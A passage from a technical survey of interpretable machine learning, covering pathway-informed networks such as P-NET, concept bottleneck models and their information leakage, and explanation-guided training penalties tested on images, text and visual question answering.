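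Glettig and colleagues found that P-NET gave some pathways consistently high importance scores across repeated runs, whereas a randomly wired network spread importance more evenly across pathways and its scores varied more between runs. They interpret this as evidence that P-NET's connections represent real biology. (For genes, both networks were less stable than a random forest or a support vector machine.) However, Esser-Skala and Fortelny got reproducible scores from P-NET even with shuffled labels. Stable scores may therefore come from units with many connections, which a random network may lack. A fairer control would shuffle the pathways while preserving each unit's number of connections, and would use the same random wiring in every run.

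Simulations offer another way to test explanations, because the researcher knows the right one. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) altered how often a single gene was mutated in half of a set of real tumours and trained P-NET to tell the halves apart. P-NET ranked the altered gene first whenever it did better than chance, but its rankings meant little otherwise. This supports P-NET's gene scores where the signal is simple and the predictions are good.

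They also simulated signals that lie only in how genes vary together, where one might expect pathway units to be most useful. With 10,000 samples and continuous data, P-NET's score rose to 0.88 as the correlations grew stronger, on a measure where guessing gives 0.50. With 1,000 samples, stronger correlations mostly made no difference. The original study had 1,013 tumours, so P-NET may have relied largely on differences in individual genes there, with the pathway units passing those differences along.

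The same paper shows that explanations can change while accuracy does not. Adding inherited gene variants to the tumour data did not improve P-NET's predictions, but it moved *BRCA2*, a known contributor to metastasis, from 388th to 78th place among 4,854 genes. *BRCA2* ranked first when P-NET used only certain sets of inherited variants, but P-NET predicted poorly from such data, and the simulations suggest that this ranking deserves little trust.

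Selby and colleagues found no study that conclusively shows that pathway units respond to both the data and the knowledge in the wiring. A direct test of concept validity would compare a unit's activation with a separate measurement of the pathway, such as the levels of the pathway's proteins in the same tumours. A test of faithfulness would change the unit's activation and check whether the prediction changes as the unit's score implies.

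## Design and labels together: concept bottleneck models

Training a pathway network does not ensure that the unit named "DNA repair" measures DNA repair. A concept bottleneck model addresses this with extra labels. Its encoder predicts concepts that experts have named, such as bone spurs in an X-ray, and its predictor works out the answer from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea, and most later work starts from that version. Researchers have since added similar layers to networks that were already trained and built a concept module into a language model, Steerling-8B.

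### What the layer does and what the labels do

For an input $x$, the encoder $g$ and the predictor $f$ compute

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}),$$

where $\hat{c}$ holds one number per concept and $\hat{y}$ is the answer. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a term to the loss that penalises each unit for departing from its concept's label. Every training example therefore needs concept labels as well as the right answer. The finished model needs only the input.

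The layer is resized at the design stage. This guarantees that the input can affect the answer only through $\hat{c}$, but it does not determine what each number in $\hat{c}$ represents. If someone swapped the labels for "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space" throughout the training data, the same architecture would learn each concept in the other's unit.

Koh and colleagues also trained a control network with the same narrow layer but without concept labels. It predicted the answers about as well as the bottleneck models, and removing the narrow layer hardly changed its error. But its activations were a poorer guide to the concepts, so the design alone did not produce them. Linear probes (simple models that predict a concept from a layer's activations) got 9 per cent of bird attributes wrong on the control network, against 3 per cent for the bottleneck models.

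### Independent, sequential and joint training

There are three ways to train the two parts. Let $L_C$ be the loss on the concepts and $L_Y$ the loss on the answer.

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the predictor separately learns the answer from the true concepts, by minimising $\sum_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)$.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way and then stays fixed, while the predictor learns from the encoder's output, by minimising $\sum_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)$.
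- In joint training, both parts learn at once, by minimising $\sum_i \left[L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda L_C(g(x_i), c_i)\right]$.

Only joint training uses the task labels to train the encoder. The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the concept labels constrain the encoder, and when $\lambda = 0$ they have no effect.

Koh and colleagues compared the three on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, and the concepts were ten features that radiologists use in grading. The second was to identify the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and the concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. In the table, the knee errors are root mean square errors, which show roughly how far a typical prediction is from the true value. The concept errors in the last row come from the linear probes.

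| Training | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| No concept labels | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

On the knee data, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the control network. On the bird data, the bottleneck did reduce accuracy, though joint training recovered most of the loss. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) describes sequential training as combining the drawbacks of the other two training methods. That roughly fits the bird results but not the knee results, where sequential training tied with joint training for the lowest error.

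The low error on bird attributes does not show that the encoder detects each attribute in the image. The original annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". An encoder could then score well by recognising a crow and predicting the labels shared by all crows, without detecting wing colour.

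Some evidence nevertheless suggests that the concepts led the models to rely more on the birds and less on the backgrounds. Koh and colleagues trained models on images in which each species had its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The control network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 per cent. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds and the background predicted it poorly.

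### Correcting a concept

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can correct that concept's value, and the predictor then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this process instead of testing it with radiologists. Their program replaced predicted concepts with the true values, which for the knees mostly came from a single radiologist's reading.

Replacing two of the ten knee concepts with their true values reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, presumably because its predictor had learned from true values. Without corrections, it was slightly worse than the others. In a joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues could not explain why correction also worked less well with a linear predictor than with a small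 neural network, even though the two were equally accurate beforehand.

Correction also helped with the birds, though making a large difference required correcting several groups of attributes. The procedure was more awkward here because the sequential and joint predictors take log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which are infinite when a concept is certain. The program therefore entered the 95th or 5th percentile of the values seen in training. Giving the joint predictor probabilities instead of log-odds made correction work better but raised the error before correction from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because they assume that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

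Mistakes by the person correcting the concepts can matter a great deal. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from computer-drawn robots of two types, where a known rule determines the type from the body parts. With the right list of concepts, replacing the model's predicted concept values with the true ones raised a standard bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5 to as much as 92 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for an ordinary network. They then compared corrections from a simulated expert and a language model, each right about 80 per cent of the time. The expert's corrections achieved 42 per cent of the possible gain, and the language model's only 11 per cent. The language model was no better than chance at spotting knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

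### Leakage: a worked case

Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common bird species, and both have a crest. The true value of the concept "crest" is always 1, so it can't help distinguish the species. But the encoder gives every bird of species A a score of 0.9 and every bird of species B a score of 0.7. Both scores correctly indicate a crest, so concept accuracy is 100 per cent. The predictor can still identify every bird's species by checking whether the score is above 0.8.

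The explanation "species A, because it has a crest" would be wrong, since species B has one too. Correcting the crest score can also cause an error. If a person confirms that a bird of species B has a crest and sets the score to 1, the predictor changes its answer from species B, which was right, to species A.

This is leakage: the predicted concept carries information that the true concept lacks. One can measure it with entropy, $H$, which is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits, and mutual information, $I$, which is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the concept-task leakage of concept $i$ as

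$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\big\{0, \ I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i)\big\}}{H(y)}.$$

With two equally common species, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The score determines the species, so $I(y; \hat{c}_i) = 1$, and the true concept is constant, so $I(y; c_i) = 0$. The leakage is therefore $1 - 0 = 1$, the highest possible value.

A predicted concept can also contain information about another concept. To measure this, Parisini and colleagues scale the information that two quantities $a$ and $b$ share by their entropies, $S(a, b) = I(a; b) / \sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}$. Inter-concept leakage is the amount by which the scaled value for two predicted concepts exceeds the value for the true ones:

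$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big\{0, \ S(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - S(c_i, c_j)\big\}.$$

Suppose that crests and long tails each occur in half of all birds, independently. The tail score is 1 for long tails and 0 for short tails. The crest score for crested birds is 0.9 if the tail is long and 0.7 if it is short. For birds without crests, it is 0.3 if the tail is long and 0.1 if it is short. The two scores share 1 bit of information, although the true concepts share none. The crest score has an entropy of 2 bits and the tail score 1 bit, so the leakage is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

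*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different measure, $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$, which is the information the whole set of scores gives about the answer beyond what all the true concepts already give. In the two-species case it is also 1 bit. If tail length determines the species in the second example, the crest score has a concept-task leakage of 1 because it reveals tail length, but $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$ is 0 because tail length is already on the list of concepts. Concept-task leakage can therefore detect a misleading name on a single unit, while $I(y; \hat{c} \mid c)$ detects information from outside the list.

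Concept accuracy detects neither problem. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes. Both had perfect concept accuracy and almost the same task accuracy. When given the true concepts, one model did as well as a predictor trained on true concepts, and the other did 67 percentage points worse. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this kind of drop in performance ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Giving the concept labels more weight in training reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

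### Irrelevant and random concepts

If predicted concepts can carry extra information, a model might do well even when its concepts have nothing to do with the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with a model that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and a predictor using their true values could only guess. The model was still right 69 per cent of the time.

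Training was sequential, so the encoder was not trained on the odd-or-even task. The leak came from the scores, because a score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between 4s and other digits, and some digits resemble a 4 more than others. The predictor used these differences. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even random concepts, defined by arbitrary cuts through the space of images, leaked in this way, and that the leak grew with the number of concepts.

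Mahinpei and colleagues did not replace a useful set of concepts with a random one, so their randomised controls, unlike the tests with shuffled pathways, do not measure how much accuracy good domain knowledge adds. They do show that a predictor's success with a concept score is not evidence that the concept is related to the answer. For example, a score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease even if the predictive information in the score is not about tremors.

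Joint training can lead a model to encode an entire unlabeled concept in its predictions for the labeled ones. In another of their experiments, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent yes-or-no traits were present, and the model had labels for only two of them. The true values of those two traits allow an AUC of at most 0.875, because the third trait decides the answer when they disagree. The jointly trained model reached 0.999.

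### Hard concepts, embeddings and side channels

The simplest remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. Researchers call rounded concepts hard and unrounded ones soft. With hard concepts, both species in the worked case get a 1 for "crest", so the leakage disappears and the model can't distinguish them better than chance. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this pattern on artificial data with deliberately uninformative concepts, where accuracy was high with soft concepts and close to 0.5 with hard ones.

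Rounding also discards information about uncertainty, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. The same paper recovers some accuracy on ambiguous data by combining hard concepts with Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random units switched off.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether hard concepts leak. Parisini and colleagues say that independently trained hard models cannot leak by definition, and they measured leakage close to zero in such models. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random hard concepts captured a surprising amount about the images, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also holds that information can pass through irrelevant hard concepts. Part of the disagreement seems to be about what "leakage" means. Even the true answers to twenty arbitrary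 yes-or-no questions can narrow down an image considerably, but the formulas above count only the information that predictions add to the true answers. Rounding the predictions to yes or no therefore doesn't make a poor list of concepts meaningful.

Concept embedding models go the other way and give each concept more room. For each concept, the encoder produces a score $\hat{c}_i$ and two vectors, $u_i$ for "present" and $v_i$ for "absent", and the predictor receives the mixture

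$$\hat{c}_i u_i + (1 - \hat{c}_i) v_i.$$

Training randomly replaces some scores with the true concept values, so the predictor learns to respond to corrections. A person who corrects a concept sets $\hat{c}_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. But the encoder computes both vectors from the image, so the selected one may still differ between species A and species B. These models often match ordinary networks in accuracy and can respond well to correction, but their concept validity is lower because the predictor uses the vector rather than the score that people read.

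A side channel is a more explicit way to supply information that the concepts miss. It adds a direct route from the image to the predictor, alongside the concepts. This improves accuracy and can keep other information out of the concept scores. But Koh and colleagues point out that the direct route may also carry information about a concept that a person is trying to correct, in which case the person can no longer change that concept in isolation.

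### Leakage scores by architecture

Skirzyński and colleagues used the robots to compare four architectures. They deliberately used an incomplete concept list, which named the six foot types in the training data, while the test robots had ten. The leakage scores below come from one training run, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs. "After correction" means that a program supplied the true value of every concept for robots whose predicted type seemed likely to change.

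| Architecture | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0% | 84.3% |

The probabilistic model represents each concept as a spread of possible values instead of a single number. The energy-based model scores how well concepts and labels fit the image and one another. Its leakage is close to zero, but it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts until someone corrects a concept. Until then, its concept scores are valid but not faithful, because they are not the reasons for the predicted label.

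The model's behaviour under correction fits this account. After the first correction, it switches to predicting from the concepts. With a complete concept list, correcting one concept per robot lowered its accuracy from 87.3 to 85.0 per cent, and correcting all the concepts raised it to 91.0 per cent.

For robots with unfamiliar feet, the concept embeddings also contained information that the predictor made little use of. A probe could recover from the embeddings, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether the feet were pointy. Leakage scores measure what information is available to the predictor, not whether the predictor relies on it.

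None of the four models exceeded the ordinary network's 88 per cent accuracy, even after correction. Only listed concepts can be corrected, so even with all of them corrected, the standard model was right about 92 per cent of robots with familiar feet but only 77 per cent of those with unfamiliar ones.

### When a program supplies the labels

Expert labels are expensive, so many researchers now get concept labels from a model that matches images with text. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, found that such labels can differ noticeably from expert ones even when experts choose the concepts. They also found no strong relation between the accuracy of the learned concepts and other measures of their quality, such as leakage.

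Skirzyński and colleagues found that correcting concept predictions usually made models with automated concepts worse. On a set of skin images, replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values raised accuracy from 69.0 to 83.8 per cent in a model trained on clinicians' labels, but lowered it from 69.7 to 68.8 per cent in one trained on automated labels. On photographs of 25 bird species, accuracy rose from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent with human labels and fell from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent with automated ones.

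To find out why, they returned to the robots and replaced each model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change whether the model marks a concept as present, so it should do no harm if the predictor relies only on that. For a standard model with concepts written by a language model, rounding lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 7.8 points, the same drop as supplying the true values caused, because the predictor had been relying on the finer detail in the scores. The test takes little computation and needs no expert labels, so it would be a sensible routine check.

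### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from how these models are defined. Training requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing more. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the requirement. The narrow layer doesn't prevent this because it limits only how many numbers pass through, and one real number can carry a great deal of information.

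The usual concept loss does little to prevent this. If the scores for two crested birds are 0.99 and 0.999, the losses are about 0.010 and 0.001, so the loss barely pushes the scores together during training. But the log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9, a difference that a predictor can easily detect. Almudévar and colleagues also object to the usual way of correcting concepts. If a unit contains more than its concept, knowing that the concept is present does not determine the unit's correct value, so setting it to the 95th percentile is only a convenient choice.

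They propose a minimal concept bottleneck model, which penalises any information that a unit $z_j$ carries about the input beyond its concept, $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$. For a yes-or-no concept this amounts to adding random noise to the unit and penalising

$$(z_j - t_j)^2, \qquad t_j = 3 \text{ if the concept is present and } -3 \text{ if it is absent.}$$

All crested birds are then pulled towards the same value, the noise masks small remaining differences, and a person who corrects the concept knows which value to enter. Moreau and colleagues instead add the square of an estimated concept-task leakage to the loss. This penalty may miss some leakage because it is calculated for one concept at a time. Two scores could each reveal nothing about the answer alone but reveal it in combination.

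In the worked case, a real bottleneck would leave the model guessing between the two species. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, considers this too great a loss of accuracy. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so the image contains information about the answer that the true concepts lack, $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$, and the model needs this information to be accurate. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts miss and if each concept's own information stays in the part of the representation that changes when the concept is corrected. To encourage this, he adds a loss term that measures the model's error when it receives all the true concepts.

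He tested the idea on birds, using only 22 concepts. He compared a hybrid model, which had 500 additional unlabeled units, with an independently trained model that had only the concepts.

| | Hybrid with 500 free units | Concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The hybrid also improved when it received corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in each model's predictor. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 units, about as many as two training runs of the concepts-only model (4.5). Without the extra loss term, they shared only 2.0. He concludes that the hybrid uses concepts much as the concepts-only model does. He also concludes that claims that leakage makes models less interpretable are unfalsifiable unless their proponents define interpretability.

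The experiment shows convincingly that leakage need not prevent correction, but it is weaker evidence about explanations. The five largest weights can all belong to concepts while 500 smaller ones together decide many answers, and the accuracy gap of 26 percentage points suggests that they do. Improvement under correction is also poor evidence of concept validity, because a correction overwrites the model's own score and tests only how the predictor responds to the true value. In Espinosa Zarlenga's results, for example, the extra loss term made even a network whose units had no concept loss correctable, although those units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of only 0.81.

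He also argues that when the list is incomplete, models without leakage cannot fully explain their predictions either. He seems to confuse the prediction with the right answer. If a model uses only 22 hard concepts, those concepts fully account for everything it predicts, including its many mistakes, but they cannot account for the bird's actual species.

How much leakage to accept therefore depends on what people will do with the explanation. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't cover, and the model's score for tumour grade may also encode information about spread. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. A separate, visible side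 channel would be safer here, because the doctor could see how much the recommendation depended on information outside the named concepts.

Some tasks do have a complete list of concepts, such as checking whether a completed Sudoku grid is valid, which 27 concepts (one for each row, column and block) fully determine. Skirzyński and colleagues tested models on this task. The models could abstain, and the aim was 99 per cent accuracy on the grids they did classify. On clearly legible grids, the standard bottleneck model could classify 80 per cent without help, compared with 3 per cent for an ordinary network.

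## During training: penalties on a network's explanations

Concept labels guide what a network computes on the way to its answer. Experts can also mark which parts of the input ought to matter, and a designer can penalise the network during training when its attributions disagree with these rationales. Researchers call this explanation-guided learning. The loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}}\big(\phi(x), r\big),$$

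where $f(x)$ is the network's output, $y$ the right answer, $\phi(x)$ the attributions and $r$ the rationale. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement costs. The architecture stays the same, and the finished network doesn't need rationales.

### The gradient penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used one of the simplest attributions, the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. They set $A_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and $A_{nd} = 0$ otherwise. With $\hat{y}_{nk}$ as the predicted probability of class $k$, their penalty is

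$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2.$$

The penalty shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features. It doesn't apply to relevant features because nobody knows in advance how large their gradients should be. Even a relevant feature can have a small gradient when an example is far from the boundary between classes.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network got 99.6 per cent of the training digits right but only 55 per cent of the test digits. With a penalty for relying on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, which the same architecture reaches on digits without squares.

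In another experiment, two rules fitted the training images perfectly. Networks consistently learned the rule about the corner pixels, but a penalty on the corners made them learn the other rule. Rationales for 50 images, 0.2 per cent of the data, were enough if every training step included some of them. Because the labels were consistent with both rules, the rationales added information that the labels lacked.

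Ross and colleagues reasoned that if a network's explanations describe its behaviour faithfully, constraining the explanations should change that behaviour. Much of the later work tests whether the explanations are faithful.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied such a penalty using 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did, so a network trained without the penalty learned to treat patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Rieger and colleagues used a program to locate the patches by colour, then penalised the network for giving them importance. They measured importance with contextual decomposition, which splits the network's output into the part due to a chosen group of pixels and the rest.

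| Training | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The improvement is small, and on images without patches, leaving the images with patches out of training achieved about half of it. The gradient penalty made the network worse, but this may not be a fair test, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings. None of the photographs showed a malignant lesion with a patch, the case where relying on patches would be most dangerous.

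The choice of attribution method can greatly affect how well a penalty works. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours for testing. The gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2 per cent. A penalty based on contextual decomposition raised it to 31 per cent, because it could apply to single pixels, which show only colour, and not to groups of pixels, which can represent shape. Both penalties worked well on the digits with grey squares.

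### How a penalty can succeed without changing behaviour

Suppose a network gives skin lesions a score for being benign. Feature $x_1$ is 1 if the lesion has a regular border, and $x_2$ is 1 if there is a patch. The patch also casts a faint tint on the skin around it, $x_3$, so $x_3$ equals $x_2$ in every training image. An expert marks the patch as irrelevant but overlooks the tint. At some point in training the network computes

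$$f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2.$$

Its gradients are 1, 2 and 0, so a squared penalty on $x_2$ costs $\lambda \cdot 2^2 = 4\lambda$. If training moves the weight of 2 from the patch to the tint, the network computes

$$f(x) = x_1 + 2x_3.$$

The gradients are now 1, 0 and 2, and the penalty is zero. Since $x_3 = x_2$, every training prediction is the same as before. If a clinic puts a patch beside a malignant lesion, the benign score still rises by 2.

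The gradients in this example are correct, because the new network uses $x_3$ and not $x_2$. But a doctor who sees no attribution on the patch will probably conclude that patches don't affect the diagnosis. If the expert had marked the tint as well, the network could have avoided the penalty only by no longer using the shortcut, which would have raised its prediction loss on the training images.

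A penalty can also vanish because the attribution itself is unfaithful and gives almost no weight to an input the network uses. If a hidden unit computes $\tanh(5x_2)$ and $x_2$ is always −1 or 1, the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is only about 0.0009 at either value, yet flipping $x_2$ changes the unit's output by about 2.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, found something similar in networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added a penalty for differences between the words in human rationales and the top layer's attention weights, which control how much that layer draws on each word's position. They then measured plausibility with several attribution methods, most of which were not used in training. The scores below are AUCs in per cent, so 100 means that every word in the rationale ranks above every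 word outside it.

| Attribution method | No penalty | Penalty on top-layer attention | Strict penalty on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Input times gradient | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

The attention penalty greatly improved the attribution it was applied to but barely changed most of the others. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network still used other words in its lower layers, where top-layer attention does not show them. The last column shows a penalty on attention rollout, which combines attention from all layers, with the explanation loss forced close to its minimum. This setup made the explanations from every attribution method more plausible, so these networks probably did rely more on the words that people had marked.

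The strict penalty also made the classifier worse. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on similar reviews and from 94.4 to 92.4 on reviews from Yelp. The attention penalty raised the score from 91.0 to 93.1 on a different set of film reviews, mostly because fewer training runs turned out badly. The gains therefore do not seem to come from greater reliance on the marked words.

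Results for text are mixed. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, penalised attention in four language models on a range of tasks. One of them, BERT, benefited when the test topics differed from the training topics, but the effects varied by task and model. How well a rationale alone supported the answer did not predict whether training on it would help.

### Irrelevant regions helped as much as relevant ones

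Even when accuracy improves, the content of the rationales may not be the cause. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran a randomised control on visual question answering, where a network answers a question about a picture. Such networks often answer from the question alone. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a network can guess "tennis" without the picture and usually be right. The VQA-CP v2 dataset makes such guesses fail by changing how common each answer is between training and testing.

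Two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved accuracy on this dataset by using human judgements of which regions matter. HINT penalises a network if its gradients rank the regions differently from people. SCR penalises it if an unimportant region influences the right answer more than an important one does. Shrestha and colleagues retrained both with random importance scores and with inverted ones, which ranked the least relevant regions highest.

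| Regions marked as important | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Without any of these penalties, the network scored 40.1 per cent. The differences in score between the variants using relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant, and the variants mostly got the same questions right and wrong.

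Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation. With relevant regions, HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent, which suggests that it weakened the learned link between questions and common answers. Weakening that link helps only when the common answers change between training and testing. On a version of the dataset where they stay the same, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent. A crude penalty that pushed all answer scores towards zero, applied to just 1 per cent of the training data, reached 48.9 per cent accuracy on VQA-CP v2 without human judgements.

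The relevant regions did have some effect on the explanations. When networks trained on them answered correctly, the most influential region was more often among the three most relevant. But this was true of only 30 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 20 per cent of SCR's.

Later work found cases where the human judgements seem to matter. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined four objectives: the network should answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when it sees only the rest, give unimportant regions little attribution, and match its attributions to human judgements of importance. On computer-generated scenes with a shifted distribution of answers, the combination raised accuracy from 36.8 to 43.8 per cent, while random rationales lowered it to 33.3 per cent.

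This control is hard to interpret because random rationales would be expected to do harm. They train the network to answer from regions that lack the evidence and to be uncertain when the evidence is present. Ying and colleagues also report a fairer comparison for the objective of answering from important regions alone. Training on random subsets of regions gave 39.1 per cent, and training on the regions humans chose gave 40.9. More than half of the gain from this objective therefore came from hiding parts of the picture, regardless of which parts. The full method still did 4.7 points better than random subsets, which is good evidence that the human judgements contributed.

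Poor annotations may explain part of the earlier negative result. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the networks receive a list of objects found by a detector instead of the picture, and the detector makes mistakes. In the training data, only 30 per cent of questions came with all the relevant objects. Researchers had also matched annotations to objects by location alone, and on average more than half of the objects this method labelled relevant were irrelevant.

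Reich and Schultz added the missing objects to the training data and matched by content as well as location. They tested on questions with shifted answers for which all the relevant objects were present. HINT then raised accuracy from 62.5 to 64.2 per cent, and VisFIS raised it to 68.8. With the uncorrected training data, HINT lowered accuracy from 55.9 to 54.8 per cent, and VisFIS raised it only to 57.6. These experiments used different data from those of Shrestha and colleagues, so they don't overturn the earlier result. But if most of the regions labelled "relevant" are actually irrelevant, they would not be expected to improve accuracy much more than random regions do.

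### Better attributions and better predictions

If penalties worked by making a network rely on the right parts of the input, attributions and accuracy on shifted data should improve together. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this on chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts, 90 per cent of the sick patients in the training data came from one source, and the test data reversed the pattern. The pneumonia test used the same design, with the direction from which the X-ray was taken in place of the source.

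They compared two gradient penalties with two methods that scramble the pixels outside an expert's mask. One method trains only on the scrambled images. The other, ActDiff, penalises differences between the hidden activations for the original and scrambled versions. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the mask and the most important pixels, divided by the total area they cover.

| Training | AUC, heart | Overlap, heart | AUC, pneumonia | Overlap, pneumonia |
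|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask (gradient penalty) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

For pneumonia, GradMask had the best attributions but predicted no better than chance, while ActDiff had the best predictions but slightly worse attributions than the ordinary network. Accuracy and overlap were correlated in an artificial task where the shortcut's location was known, but Viviano and colleagues found no such relationship in the X-rays. One likely reason is that a mask cannot exclude a shortcut that is also present inside it, such as a difference in contrast between X-ray machines.

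Scrambling could also make predictions worse. When the source of the X-rays was unrelated to disease, ActDiff lowered the AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63.

### Augmentation against attribution penalties

A rationale can thus enter training in two ways. It can determine which attributions to penalise, or it can determine how to alter the training images, which is a form of data augmentation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared the two under controlled conditions. They pasted pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories onto unrelated photographs, so the outline of the item provided an exact rationale. They then added one of three shortcuts:

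- a coloured square in the upper left corner
- a background whose subject depended on the item
- a colour tint over the whole image.

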